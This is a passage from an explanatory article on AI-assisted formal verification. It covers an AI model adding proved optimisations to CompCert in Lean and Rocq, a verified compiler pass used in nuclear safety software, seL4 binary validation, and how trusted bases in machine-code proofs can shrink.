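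AI was more useful for extending the verified part. Wang and colleagues gave the model GPT-6 Astra 24 hours to improve the code that each version of the compiler produces. In Lean, it added three new optimisations with proofs, and the compiled test programs ran 11.7% faster than those from the original CompCert. In Rocq, it added no new verified optimisation, and the improvement was 2.3%. Each language had only one trial, so the difference may not be due to Lean. In both languages, the main theorem still held under the same assumptions. Users do not have to trust any of the 2,833 lines that Astra changed in the Lean compiler.

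People have also made trusted bases smaller without AI. Framatome, which builds control systems for nuclear power plants, uses CompCert to compile software that can shut down a reactor. The software copies many small blocks of data, and CompCert's unverified final stage used to expand each copy into machine instructions. *Certified Compilation in the TELEPERM XS Nuclear Safety I&C Platform* (Berard and Kreckel, 2026) describes a new, verified compiler pass that expands the copies earlier. This removes the expansion of memory copies, in which Monniaux and Boulmé had reported silent errors, from the trusted base.

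Researchers had also removed the compiler from the trusted base before 2026. Gernot Heiser, who led the design of seL4, preferred validating GCC's output to using CompCert, because CompCert and the seL4 proof use different logics and he could not be certain that they make the same assumptions about C. In 2013 Thomas Sewell, Magnus Myreen and Gerwin Klein published such a validation, which extended the seL4 proof to the compiled binary. People no longer had to trust the compiler, but they did have to trust a model of the ARM processor, automatic solvers and the tools that connected them. The 2026 proofs about machine code involve much the same exchange.

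Better AI has made that exchange practical for many more programs. No team of human experts could have written Anthropic and Theorem's 180 million lines of proof. The methods that determine what those proofs depend on, such as processor semantics, translation validation and small kernels, are older than language models. con-leche needed both AI and earlier work, since Claude wrote its proof by following a model of Lean's logic that Carneiro had already worked out.

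Nobody has measured the two effects separately. That would require changing only the AI model and keeping the program, theorem and tools the same. Even then, a better model would probably finish more proofs without changing what each one depends on. To shrink the trusted base, somebody has to use the extra capacity on one of its components. One candidate is Lean's compiler, since de Moura says Lean's developers want to verify parts of it. If they succeed, programs like lean-zip will depend on less unverified code, and nobody will have to repeat the proof for each new binary.
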